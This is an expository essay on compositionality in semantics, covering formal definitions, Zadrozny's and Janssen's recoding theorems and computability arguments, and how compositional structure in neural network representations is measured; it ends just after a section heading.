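# Functional and Computability Readings of Compositionality, and How Compositional Structure in Neural Representations Is Tested

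## What compositionality claims, and two ways to read it

A language or other system of symbols is compositional when the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. Linguists and philosophers have argued over this principle since Gottlob Frege, the German logician usually credited with it, and most present-day work in formal semantics assumes it. Since the 1980s, researchers have had a parallel argument about neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and one can ask whether the list for "red square" follows in some regular way from how the network represents "red" and "square". The word "depends" can be read in two ways. If it means only "is a function of", almost any system is compositional. If it means that someone could work out the meaning of the whole from the parts, the claim is stronger, though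 how much stronger is not obvious.

The clause about how the parts fit together is needed because the same parts can form expressions with different meanings. In the fourteenth century John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality I*, a survey of the formal variants of the principle, that this view gives "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" the same meaning, since they have the same parts. Structure can also differ when the words and their order are the same. A "large horse painting" can be either a large painting of a horse or a painting of a large horse.

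The word "only" also excludes some influences on meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on the earlier conversation, the speaker's intentions or how the words sound. It can depend on them indirectly, through the sentence's parts. For example, who "she" refers to varies with the speaker, so the meaning of a sentence containing "she" varies too. Idioms are harder to accommodate. "Kicked the bucket" can mean "died" but "kicked the pail" cannot, although the two phrases have the same structure and "bucket" and "pail" mean the same.

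### The formal statement

The usual formal version goes back to the logician Richard Montague, in 1970. It needs a grammar and an assignment of meanings. In Pagin and Westerståhl's version the grammar has a set of atoms (roughly, words) and some operations that build larger expressions out of smaller ones. Suppose the atoms include "most", "dog" and "bark". One operation, α, joins a determiner to a noun, and another, β, joins a noun phrase to a verb:

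α(most, dog) = most dogs

β(most dogs, bark) = most dogs bark

The operations are partial, which means that they have no value for unsuitable inputs: β gives nothing when its second input is "dog". The assignment of meanings is a function μ that takes each meaningful expression to some item in a set of meanings. Then μ is compositional if for every operation α there is a function r on meanings such that, whenever the complex expression has a meaning,

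μ(α(e₁, …, eₙ)) = r(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ)).

The function r is the composition rule for α, and each operation has its own rule. In the example, the rule for α takes the meanings of "most" and "dog" to the meaning of "most dogs", and the rule for β takes that result and the meaning of "bark" to the meaning of the sentence. Joining the words and then looking up the meaning gives the same result as looking up the meanings and then combining them. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, and the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) presents Montague's proposal in these terms.

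The rule r takes meanings, not words, as inputs, so replacing a word with another that has the same meaning doesn't change the output. The equation doesn't specify what a meaning is. Pagin and Westerståhl stress that compositionality is a formal property of a semantics relative to a syntax, and that one language can have it for one kind of meaning and lack it for another. Suppose the meaning of a sentence is just its truth value. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" are both true, but adding "Necessarily" in front leaves only the second true. The rule would have to give different outputs for the same inputs, so no such rule exists. Rudolf Carnap solved this problem by using a richer kind of meaning, which fixes a sentence's truth value in every possible situation.

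The equation refers only to the immediate parts of an expression, so the meaning of "book thieves steal" depends on the meaning of "book thieves" as a unit and the meaning of "steal". If "biblioklepts" means the same as "book thieves", then "biblioklepts steal" must mean the same as "book thieves steal". A weaker version of the principle lets the meaning of the whole depend on the entire structure down to the single words, so the two sentences may differ in meaning.

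### The functional reading

On the functional reading, a system is compositional if some function, however arbitrary, maps the structure and the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. A function only has to give each input a single output. It doesn't have to be simple, and nobody has to know what it is. Taken literally, the equation above states only this reading.

The substitution principle is a more practical version of the same idea. Under this principle, replacing a part with another that has the same meaning does not change the meaning of the whole. If "perspires" and "sweats" are synonyms, "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats" must be synonyms too. Frege stated a case of this principle in 1892, for the reference of words and sentences. The principle follows from the functional reading because swapping synonyms does not change the function's inputs.

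Pagin and Westerståhl prove the converse by constructing a composition rule r for α. They assume that replacing a part with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole, and that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. Given some meanings, they take expressions that have them, join those expressions with α, and let r output the meaning that μ assigns to the result. The choice of expressions doesn't matter, because the substitution principle guarantees that any others with the same meanings would give the same output. Where no suitable expressions exist, r can stay undefined. So r exists, and the two formulations are equivalent.

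The proof copies the values of μ into a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination. This table counts as a rule under the functional reading, though it is not a rule in the ordinary sense.

The equivalence in this form allows several parts to change at once. The Internet Encyclopedia's substitution principle changes only one at a time, and the logician Wilfrid Hodges showed in 2001 that the equivalence holds for that version under a further condition. Synonyms must be exchangeable without making a meaningful expression meaningless, an idea that goes back to Edmund Husserl. Pagin and Westerståhl explain in *Compositionality*, a handbook chapter, that this condition is enough because it lets one replace many parts one by one, with a meaningful expression at every step. Hodges's example of how this can otherwise fail is the change from "deeply sleeping" to "fast asleep", which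 has to pass through "fast sleeping" or "deeply asleep". If neither of those phrases means anything, single substitutions cannot connect the original two, which could then differ in meaning without breaking the one-at-a-time principle. English probably does not meet Husserl's condition. "Likely" and "probable" are near synonyms, yet "the Spurs are likely to win" is fine and "the Spurs are probable to win" is not.

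So a counterexample to the functional reading requires two expressions that have the same structure and pairwise synonymous parts but differ in meaning. If no two expressions in a language mean the same, no such pair can exist, and the language satisfies the functional reading whatever its sentences mean. A language in which every expression has the same meaning also satisfies it. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that removing a few redundant words can turn a language that fails the functional reading into one that satisfies it.

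The encyclopedia's own illustration is a set of French sentences with deliberately mismatched meanings:

| Sentence | Meaning assigned |
|---|---|
| Le chien aboie | The dog barks |
| Le chat aboie | The cat dances |
| Le chat pue | The skunk eats |

The first two sentences share a verb and the last two share a noun phrase, but the meanings on the right reflect neither overlap. The table still defines a function from structure and word meanings to sentence meanings. Without synonyms, any assignment of meanings to these sentences would satisfy the functional reading. If "minou" meant exactly what "chat" means, but "Le minou aboie" meant that the cat sleeps, the same structure and word meanings would give two different sentence meanings, and the functional reading would fail.

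Pelletier's *Semantic Compositionality* gives a more systematic example, a language in which colour words always apply to the speaker's favourite pet, whatever the subject of the sentence. "My house is large" has its usual meaning, but "My house is yellow" means that my turtle is yellow, if the turtle is my favourite pet. The definition of a function allows this, though Pelletier remarks that most people would find it contrary to the intent of the principle. Zadrozny's 1994 theorem goes further and shows how to recode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one.

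### New sentences, and the computability reading

The main reason to want more than a function is that speakers can understand sentences they have never met. English speakers understand "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" the first time they hear it. Nobody taught them what it means, but they have learned the words and can tell which word goes with which. If that is enough to work out the meaning, it explains how they understand the sentence. According to the argument from novelty, this is the best explanation of what speakers can do, so English is compositional. It does not matter much whether the number of English sentences is infinite. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets that question aside because, in any case, people can use far too many expressions to memorise them all.

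The argument is weaker than it looks, because hearers can also use the earlier conversation and what they see around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of chess notation. The line "Nb5" records that a knight moves to b5. It doesn't specify which knight or where it came from, but a reader who has followed the game from the start can tell, even if the line is new to them. If the line's meaning is the particular move, the notation is not compositional, yet people still understand it. One can preserve compositionality by saying the line means only that some knight moves to b5, but then readers need something besides that meaning to identify the actual move. Stephen Schiffer objects on different grounds that speakers might work out a sentence's meaning using the words themselves and not just their meanings, a procedure that would explain understanding without being compositional.

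The 2025 revision of the Stanford entry adds large language models to the list of difficulties. These models produce and process new sentences. If it turned out that they do so without anything like a compositional semantics inside, they would be a working example of the very ability that compositionality is supposed to explain. Nobody has settled whether that is the case, which gives the question about networks some interest for the philosophy of language as well. (The models have seen vastly more text than any child, so even a clear answer about them would leave room for argument about people.)

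Taken at face value, the argument supports more than the existence of a function. A learner of the mismatched French could know what "chien" and "pue" mean, and how the sentence is put together grammatically, and still not know what "Le chien pue" means. Its meaning is a separate entry in the table, which someone would have to tell them. English idioms are like this, and speakers learn them one by one. If most of a language were like this, there would be no understanding of new sentences to explain.

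On the computability reading, a system is compositional if the meaning of an expression can be "worked out", as the Internet Encyclopedia puts it, from its structure and the meanings of its simple parts by a procedure that finishes after finitely many steps. Any system that is compositional in this sense is also compositional on the functional reading, since the output of such a procedure is a function of its inputs. The reverse does not hold, because some functions cannot be computed by any procedure.

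Applying this strictly requires treating meanings as things a procedure can operate on. Pagin and Westerståhl do so by giving meanings a structure, with a finite set of basic meanings and a finite set of elementary operations that generate all the others from them. If a cognitively plausible procedure can carry out each elementary operation, the whole meaning function is computable.

The encyclopedia warns, about its own definition, that the same keystrokes that type a sentence in a word processor might trigger a complicated series of moves in a role-playing game. Both programs compute their outputs from the keys, but the outputs have nothing in common. Similarly, the computability reading requires only that the rules be finite and free of randomness. Pelletier's colour words would meet this requirement, because "apply the colour to the speaker's favourite pet" is a very easy rule to follow.

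An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* makes the point with a language invented by the philosopher Zoltán Szabó. Crypto-English is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" have exchanged meanings, along with any sentences synonymous with either. If English is compositional in the functional sense, so is Crypto-English. If the meanings of English sentences are easy to compute, those of Crypto-English are only slightly harder, since one can compute the English meaning and then check whether it is one of the two that were exchanged. Requiring that meanings be quick to compute therefore does not exclude Crypto-English. Grandy and Pagin have tried to derive stronger constraints from the idea of computation, but requiring only a finite procedure still allows many ways of assigning meanings to sentences.

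### From sentences to activation vectors

To ask these questions about a network, we treat the input as the expression and the representation as the meaning. The representation is the vector of activations that the network produces for that input at a stated layer. The formal framework makes no assumption about what meanings are, so we can apply it without settling whether such a vector deserves the name "meaning". The claim that a network is compositional is incomplete unless it specifies a layer, because vectors at one layer may satisfy the equation while vectors at another do not.

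An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, apply the definition almost word for word. They trained small transformers on artificial commands such as "jump twice", then fitted a rule that predicts the vector of a combination from the vectors of its two parts. Their "homomorphism error" is the average distance between the predicted and actual vectors. In their version, the equation holds only approximately, which is unavoidable with real activations, and the rule has to be fitted, whereas the definition only requires that one exist.

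But the translation leaves open what the parts are. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) explicitly assumes, for its measurements on phrases, that we always know how to divide a phrase into two pieces, and it takes the division from grammatical annotations. English phrases have a tradition of syntax to guide the division, but other inputs don't. For a no-left-turn sign, the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone has to choose the parts. The shape, the colour pattern and the arrow are a reasonable choice, since they turn up in other signs and contribute much the same thing each time.

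The vectors for the parts and the whole must also be chosen, and a careless choice can determine the result in advance. In An and Du's experiments, the vector for "jump twice" is defined as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice" within the command. A rule that averages those two vectors therefore has zero error in any network, trained or untrained. Their fitted rules did show varying errors, but these must reflect how well the rules were fitted as much as how the network combines words. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, instead treats the vectors of the parts as unknowns, chosen so that their combinations come as close as possible to the network's own vectors. He warns that some composition rules make the solution trivial.

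The word "functional" has at least three uses in this literature. In "functional reading" it refers to functions in the mathematical sense, and Pelletier's label "functional compositionality" means the same. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used that label differently in 1990, for systems with reliable processes for building a complex representation from its parts and recovering them, whether or not the parts are visibly present in it.

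In recent papers on language models, "functional" often just means performance on tasks. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) use it this way in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, where they contrast "functional" with "representational" evaluation. One of their tasks is to judge whether a sentence with an adjective entails the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested". Performance was erratic; for example, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored about 78 out of 100 in its base form and 18 after further training to follow instructions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal vectors nevertheless predicted the right answer better than chance throughout, and Dhar, Peng and Søgaard conclude that the models reliably develop compositional representations.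 By the definitions used here, that conclusion does not follow. The classifiers show only that the vectors contain information about the answer, not that the vector for "alleged thief" depends only on something for "alleged" and something for "thief", let alone that it can be computed from them.

### Nine coloured shapes

A small example is enough to show the two readings at work on a network. Take three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and a network whose inputs are single coloured shapes. There are six parts, one operation that joins a colour to a shape, and nine possible inputs. Pick a layer and write v(red, circle) for the vector that the network produces there for a red circle. The representations are compositional if there are a vector p for each colour, a vector q for each shape, and a composition rule r such that, for all nine inputs,

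v(colour, shape) = r(p(colour), q(shape)).

The network never receives a colour or a shape on its own, so it produces no vectors for these parts. One has to choose or estimate those vectors, as Andreas does.

On the functional reading there is nothing to find out, because a lookup table can always satisfy the equation exactly. We can assign any three different vectors to the colours and any three to the shapes, and let r be a table with nine lines. As in the French example, the equation would still hold if we shuffled the nine vectors at random, so that the red circle got the blue square's vector, for instance. The lookup table also satisfies the computability reading, since looking up one of nine lines (with the numbers stored to finite precision) is a finite procedure.

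Learning anything about the network requires a stricter test than either reading provides. One option is to restrict r, for instance to plain addition, so that six vectors have to account for nine. Another is to fit r on eight of the inputs and measure how close it comes on the ninth, for which a lookup table would have no entry. Like the spacecraft from Saturn, the held-out input combines familiar parts in a familiar structure, but no one has supplied the result.

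## Zadrozny's theorem: any assignment of meanings can be recoded as compositional

If a language has synonyms, the functional reading can fail, as it did with "minou" and "chat" in the French example. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that one can always remove such a failure by replacing the meanings with new ones from which the old ones can be recovered. He concluded that the standard definition of compositionality is "formally vacuous". Several philosophers and linguists disputed this conclusion, though mostly not the mathematics.

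The theorem is about a language in which every complex expression comes from joining two simpler ones. Write s·t for the result of joining s and t. Meanings belong to structured expressions and not to strings of words, so (a·b)·c and a·(b·c) count as different expressions. Let S be the set of expressions, and let m be any function at all that gives each of them a meaning. Then there is another function μ on S, whose values are themselves functions, such that for all s and t in S

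μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation makes μ compositional, and μ's composition rule applies the new meaning of the first part to the new meaning of the second. The second equation lets us recover the old meaning of s by applying μ(s) to s. Zadrozny extends the result to languages in which only some expressions can combine, and treats further grammatical operations as extra symbols.

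The original m can be very disorderly. Zadrozny's earlier *On compositional semantics* (1992) describes strings of the digits 0 to 7, where a random function decides whether each string is read in base 8 or base 10. If it picks base 8 for "17" and base 10 for "15", both mean fifteen. Appending a 1 to each gives "171", which means 121 or 171, and "151", which means 105 or 151. The longer strings therefore differ in meaning whatever the random function picks, and no rule can get both meanings from fifteen and one. The theorem still supplies a compositional μ for this language.

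### The construction

In set theory a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. Zadrozny builds every μ(s) directly as such a set. His simplest example has five expressions, "high", "wall", "seas", "high wall" and the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea. The new meanings of the two nouns and the two phrases contain one pair each:

μ(wall) = {(wall, m(wall))}

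μ(seas) = {(seas, m(seas))}

μ(high wall) = {(high wall, m(high wall))}

μ(high seas) = {(high seas, m(high seas))}

The new meaning of "high" also lists what happens when "high" joins each noun:

μ(high) = {(high, m(high)), (μ(wall), μ(high wall)), (μ(seas), μ(high seas))}

The new meaning of "high seas" is the output that μ(high) gives for the input μ(seas). The first entry of that output is the old meaning, the open sea. The idiom causes no trouble because every phrase has its own entry, including the ordinary "high wall".

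In general,

μ(s) = {(s, m(s))} ∪ {(μ(t), μ(s·t)) : t in S}.

This definition is circular. The theorem lets any expression join any other, including itself, so μ(s) contains a pair whose first member is μ(s). Standard set theory has an axiom, foundation, that forbids a set from containing itself, even indirectly. Zadrozny therefore uses an alternative set theory due to Peter Aczel, which drops that axiom and allows such sets (called non-well-founded sets, or hypersets). He introduces an unknown X for every expression and writes the definition as a system of equations:

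Xₛ = {(s, m(s))} ∪ {(Xₜ, Xₛ.ₜ) : t in S}.

The solution lemma guarantees that these equations have exactly one solution, and μ(s) is the set it assigns to Xₛ. Aczel's theory is consistent if standard set theory is. The pair (s, m(s)) also makes μ(s) different for every expression, so no list can contain two conflicting entries for the same input.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, showed that none of this machinery is necessary. Pair each expression with its meaning:

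μ(e) = (e, m(e)).

The new value of each expression s is the pair (s, m(s)), where m(s) is its old meaning. No two expressions have the same value, so there are no synonyms left to produce a counterexample to compositionality. The composition rule takes (s, m(s)) and (t, m(t)), joins s and t, and outputs (s·t, m(s·t)). It never uses the old meanings of the parts. Westerståhl considered this device completely trivial and offered it to show how little the larger theorem proves.

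The computability reading, which requires a finite procedure, excludes only uncomputable assignments of meanings. If a procedure can list the expressions and compute m, then the rule for pairs is also computable, since joining two expressions and computing the meaning of the result takes finitely many steps. Zadrozny proved the same for his own μ and concluded that computability is too weak a condition.

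### Janssen's theorem changes the syntax

Theo Janssen had obtained a similar result in the 1980s. He showed that any set of strings a computer program can list, with any meanings assigned to them, has a grammar under which those meanings are compositional. As Szabó (2008) explains in *The Case for Compositionality*, Janssen replaces the syntactic operations, while Zadrozny replaces the meanings.

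Janssen's result lets us choose a new grammar for the strings, and Westerståhl notes that even if they came with a natural grammar, the new one need not preserve any of it. But compositionality is a relation between meanings and a given structure, so a result that leaves the structure open cannot show that the principle is empty. Janssen himself warned that results of this type do not help anyone find an interesting semantics.

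Westerståhl also discusses an argument by Johan van Benthem that does not require changing the syntax. One can choose the meanings of single words and the composition rules arbitrarily, and these determine the meanings of all complex expressions. However, this gives no control over what the complex expressions mean, which is usually the point in dispute in debates about compositionality.

### Objections and a reply

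Westerståhl borrows a test case from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in the same circumstances, so they are synonymous if a sentence's meaning is its truth conditions. But if "He whistles" follows the first sentence, "he" refers back to the man in the park, while after the second it has nothing to refer back to. The two discourses have the same structure and synonymous parts but differ in meaning, so no composition rule exists for this syntax and these meanings.

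Groenendijk and Stokhof responded by including a sentence's effect on later pronouns in its meaning. They changed the meanings too, but in a way that explains why the two sentences behave differently. Zadrozny's recoding and the pairing device separate the two sentences only because the sentences are different expressions, and would do the same for any other two expressions.

In 1998, Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected that Zadrozny's new values are not meanings. By Pelletier's later account, they called the result at most a compositional theory of "pointers to meanings". Pelletier also reports Josh Dever's 1999 objection, which divides μ(s) into a "manifest" meaning, the entry for m(s), and an "occult" meaning, everything else on the list. Only the occult entries are used to work out the value of a whole from its parts, so changing every manifest meaning in the language would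 leave the procedure the same.

Dever also considered recodings that must preserve some of the original meanings. A compositional recoding is always possible if only whole sentences must keep their meanings, because the smaller expressions can carry occult meanings. It is not always possible if individual words must keep theirs, but one word with an occult meaning removes the constraint from every sentence that contains it.

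Lappin and Zadrozny answered these critics in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000). They point out that replacing meanings with functions has been normal practice since Montague, and that the old meaning is always recoverable. Their main argument is that if m gives two expressions the same meaning, but replacing one with the other changes the meaning of some larger expression, then any compositional function must give them different values. They regard this as a consequence of the definition, not a trick. Two expressions can be synonymous in the sense of meaning the same on their own, or in the stronger sense of being interchangeable everywhere. Lappin and Zadrozny offer a proof that μ can give the same value to any two expressions that are synonymous in the stronger sense.

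Their construction replaces the first entry (s, m(s)) with (end, m(s)), where "end" marks the end of the expression, so that the new meaning of s no longer includes its spelling. This creates a problem, which is not handled in the proof. Suppose a language has the words "high", "sea" and "ocean" and the phrases "high sea" and "high ocean". Let "sea" and "ocean" mean the same, while "high sea" means open water and "high ocean" means an ocean far above the ground. The new meanings of "sea" and "ocean" are now the same set, so the list for "high" contains two different outputs for one input and is not a function. The claim is still true and can be proved more easily. Let μ(e) be the set of all expressions that are interchangeable with e everywhere. This μ is compositional, interchangeable expressions have the same value, and m can be recovered because all members of the set share one meaning.

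The reply is correct about what a compositional recoding has to do. But it also implies that Westerståhl was right, since the original m in these cases is not compositional and only its replacement is. The theorem shows that for every m there is another assignment that is compositional and from which m can be recovered, and pairs are enough to prove this. The theorem does not show that the functional reading holds for a particular m.

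Lappin and Zadrozny concluded instead that semantics can do without the principle of compositionality. They describe systematic theories in which the meanings of the parts determine a set of possible interpretations for an ambiguous sentence, and the context selects one.

### Restricting the permitted functions

Zadrozny's own remedy was to require the meaning function to belong to some stated class, such as the polynomials. He called a semantics that meets the requirement "systematic". His example uses two grammars for ordinary numerals. The first builds a numeral by adding a digit at the right-hand end, and its rule is a simple polynomial:

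μ(ND) = 10 × μ(N) + μ(D),

where N is the shorter numeral and D is the new digit. Adding 5 to the right of "12" gives 10 × 12 + 5 = 125.

The second grammar adds the digit at the left-hand end. A 1 is worth ten in front of "5" but a hundred in front of "25", so the digit's contribution depends on the length of the numeral. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in μ(D) and μ(N) can give the value of the new numeral in every case. Fix the new digit as 1 and let n be the value of the original numeral. The polynomial would have to equal n + 10 for n from 0 to 9, n + 100 for n from 10 to 99, n + 1000 for n from 100 to 999, and so on. Two polynomials are identical if they agree at more points than either one's degree. Because the ranges keep growing, one of them must contain enough points to force the polynomial to equal n plus that range's power of ten for every n. It then gives the wrong answer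 for numerals of other lengths.

The example fails more badly than he says. His second grammar builds "105" by putting "1" in front of "05", and "05" has the same value as "5". But putting "1" in front of "5" gives fifteen. The structure and the meanings of the parts are the same in both cases, but the numbers differ, so no function, polynomial or otherwise, can serve as the rule.

Richer meanings also bring the polynomials back. Let each numeral stand for two numbers, its value and ten to the power of its length, so that "5" means (5, 10) and "05" means (5, 100). Adding a digit with value d in front of a numeral with meaning (n, k) then gives

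(d × k + n, 10 × k).

Both entries are polynomials, and putting "1" in front of "05" correctly gives 105. Restricting the functions excludes the second grammar only if a numeral must mean only its value.

The random bases show better what restricting the functions can do. Because no two digits have the same value, a table with 64 lines can give the meaning of every two-digit string as a function of its digits' values. But if the function must be a first-degree polynomial, and "00" means 0, "01" means 1 and "10" means 8, then it has to be 8 times the first digit plus the second, and "20" has to mean 16. If the random function reads "20" in base 10, the string means 20 instead, which refutes the claim that a first-degree polynomial gives the meanings. Zadrozny makes the same point about his numerals, where three values determine a first-degree rule. He also warns that polynomials of unlimited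 degree can fit any finite list of values, so the degree has to be limited too. He left open which class of functions would suit a natural language.

### Networks that give every input its own vector

For a network, the vectors play the part of m, and the network fixes them. But the recoding may not be needed. If different parts always have different vectors, the network is already in the condition that the pairing device creates on purpose. Take the vectors that a language model produces for "brown" and for "dog" as separate inputs. A rule for combining them is to identify the two words from their vectors, join them, run the model on "brown dog" and output the resulting vector. This is a function of the part vectors. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, it is also a finite procedure. The same rule works for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. (Causal tests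 of networks face an analogous problem when they allow arbitrary mappings.)

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the standard architecture of language models almost always meets the condition. They studied decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, and the vector that such a model produces at the last position of its input. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum input length and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. They also assume that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the mapping from inputs to last-position vectors is, with probability one, one-to-one, meaning that different inputs never give the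 same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two inputs and treat the squared distance between the inputs' vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They find one setting of the weights that gives the two inputs different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights give the inputs the same vector with probability zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs of inputs, this holds for all of them at once. They also show that, except in cases with probability zero, a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume onto a set with none, so training preserves the result.

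Exceptions can still be constructed by hand. If two words have exactly the same input vector, swapping them doesn't change the output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also points out that transformer components are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, and counts language models as invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real ones.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 passages of text and code and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about five billion comparisons. No two vectors came within a millionth of each other, the threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. In a second test, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten passages with the closest vectors and added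 every word piece in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, also produced no collisions.

They also recovered the inputs with an algorithm that works through a text from left to right, trying candidates for each word piece until the model's vector matches the observed one. It reconstructed 100 inputs of 20 word pieces from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm uses the vectors at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from the last vector alone.

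In a network, two parts with identical vectors are the equivalent of synonyms. The functional reading would fail if red and green had the same part vector but the red circle and the green circle had different vectors. This cannot happen if the part vectors are the model's own input vectors, because the model computes everything else from those and their positions, but it can happen if the chosen part vectors discard information. For example, if the vector for a clause is the average of its word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. Yet a model will normally produce different vectors for "Alice says dog bites man" and "Alice says man bites dog". The functional reading is then false when the parts are averages, though a different choice of parts would avoid the problem.

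Suppose we require instead that parts with close vectors form wholes with close vectors. In one version, the distance between two wholes must be at most K times the distance between the parts that differ, for some fixed number K. A network can fail this test even if no two parts have the same vector. If the vectors for "red" and "crimson" were 0.1 apart and those for "red square" and "crimson square" were 5 apart, K would have to be at least 50. Some K always exists for a finite set of inputs with different part vectors, so we have to choose K before looking at the results.

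The stricter requirement also excludes rules that depend on very small differences between vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee recovery of a word piece only if the error in its vector is less than half the smallest gap between candidates. If two vectors are 0.001 apart, an error larger than 0.0005 can cause one to be mistaken for the other, and a rule that identifies the parts before combining them might then return a completely different whole. But it is not always right to require that similar parts produce similar wholes. "Seven" and "eight" may well have similar vectors, while "seven is even" and "eight is even" differ in truth value.

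### Substituting synonyms in trained networks

Just before the period of large language models, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) applied substitution directly to neural networks in *Compositionality decomposed*. They accepted that the bare principle is formally vacuous and looked for behaviour that would count as compositional. They trained a recurrent network (an LSTM), a convolutional network and a transformer to carry out written instructions on strings of symbols. For example, "repeat A B C" should produce "A B C A B C". The data set had about 100,000 examples.

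They introduced synonyms for four of the instruction words, such as "repeat_syn" for "repeat". In one version of the training data, the synonym replaced the original in half of its occurrences. In a harder version, the synonym appeared in only 0.1 percent of the training examples, and only in instructions that contained no other instruction word. They then replaced a word with its synonym in test instructions and recorded how often the network's output stayed exactly the same, whether or not it was correct.

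| Share of outputs unchanged | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym as common as the original | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Synonym rare and only in simple instructions | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The synonyms in this test have the same meaning in the task, but the networks gave them different input vectors. In the transformer, the cosine distance between a word and its synonym averaged 0.08 when both were equally common and 0.37 when the synonym was rare, compared with 0.78 between different instruction words. The functional reading covers only parts with identical vectors, so even the LSTM's score of 0.60 is not a counterexample to it. The scores measure whether a network has learned that two words are interchangeable in the task, which is a narrower and more useful property.

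Even a high score is ambiguous, because a network that learned each word separately and correctly would also give matching outputs. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs in which at least one output was wrong. With rare synonyms, the two outputs matched in 34 percent of those pairs for the transformer, 14 percent for the LSTM and 9 percent for the convolutional network. They concluded that none of the three really treated the words as synonyms. They trained each kind of network only three times, without tuning the settings, and cautioned against drawing general conclusions about the architectures.

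## Computable composition: Grandy's argument and Pagin's complexity result

A hearer needs some way to work out the meaning of a new sentence, and a composition rule can exist without providing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names a 1990 paper by the philosopher Richard Grandy, *Understanding and the Principle of Compositionality*, as the standard source for the view that compositionality involves computability and not merely a function. The two ideas are easy to conflate. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the meaning of a phrase as a function of the meanings of its parts and how they combine, and in the next sentence suggests thinking of this as a recursive process.

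The case for requiring a procedure starts from the fact that a speaker has learned a limited number of words and constructions and has a second or two to interpret a sentence. If that knowledge is enough for her to understand the sentence, some finite series of steps must lead from the knowledge to the meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that any definition of "depends" should be true of the languages people speak and should explain how people learn and understand them. The functional reading does not explain how people do either.

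Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality II* credits Grandy with the point that the number of meanings need not be infinite, only too large for a person to learn one by one. (The Sanskrit grammarian Patañjali had a similar thought in the first or second century BC. In his story, Bṛhaspati recites words to Indra one by one for a thousand divine years without reaching the end.) Even infinitely many sentences would be easy to learn if they all meant that snow is white.

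Pagin and Westerståhl also question a premise of the argument, that unused sentences already have meanings. Perhaps a community has only given meanings to the sentences it has used so far, and adds more whenever someone says something new. There would then be no infinite assignment of meanings to learn. They find a better argument in the fact that listeners to the same news broadcast understand its new sentences in much the same way, far more often than chance would allow. If the meanings are computable, listeners don't have to guess them, which would explain the agreement whether or not the sentences had meanings in advance.

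### A rule that no procedure computes

A small artificial language shows that the computability reading is strictly stronger than the functional one. It has one word, a, and one operation, s, which applies to any expression. The expressions are a, s(a), s(s(a)) and so on. Now list all computer programs that run without input, in some fixed order, and number them from 0. Let h(n) be 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. The meaning of the expression with n applications of s is the pair

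(n, h(n)).

No two expressions have the same meaning, because each has a different n. The language therefore satisfies the functional reading, and the composition rule for s takes (n, h(n)) to (n + 1, h(n + 1)). But no procedure can compute this rule. If one could, we could start with the meaning of a, which is a single pair, apply the procedure n times and read off whether program n stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine this for every n. Giving the procedure the whole structure of the expression, as the Internet Encyclopedia's definition does, doesn't help, because the structure only supplies n and the procedure would still have to compute h.

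The meaning must include n for a composition function to exist. Without n, the only meanings would be 0 and 1, and a composition rule for s would be a two-line table. Applying that table repeatedly would compute h, which is uncomputable, so no such rule exists. Including n, like Westerståhl's pairing of expressions with meanings, gives different expressions different meanings. This guarantees a composition function but cannot make it computable.

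If we keep only the expressions with at most a thousand applications of s, the readings no longer differ, because a procedure can look up the 1,001 values of h in a table. We may not know which table is correct, but the definition requires only that such a procedure exist. The argument about hearers was meant to establish more than this, since a hearer must also have the procedure.

### Computable from the words, or from their meanings

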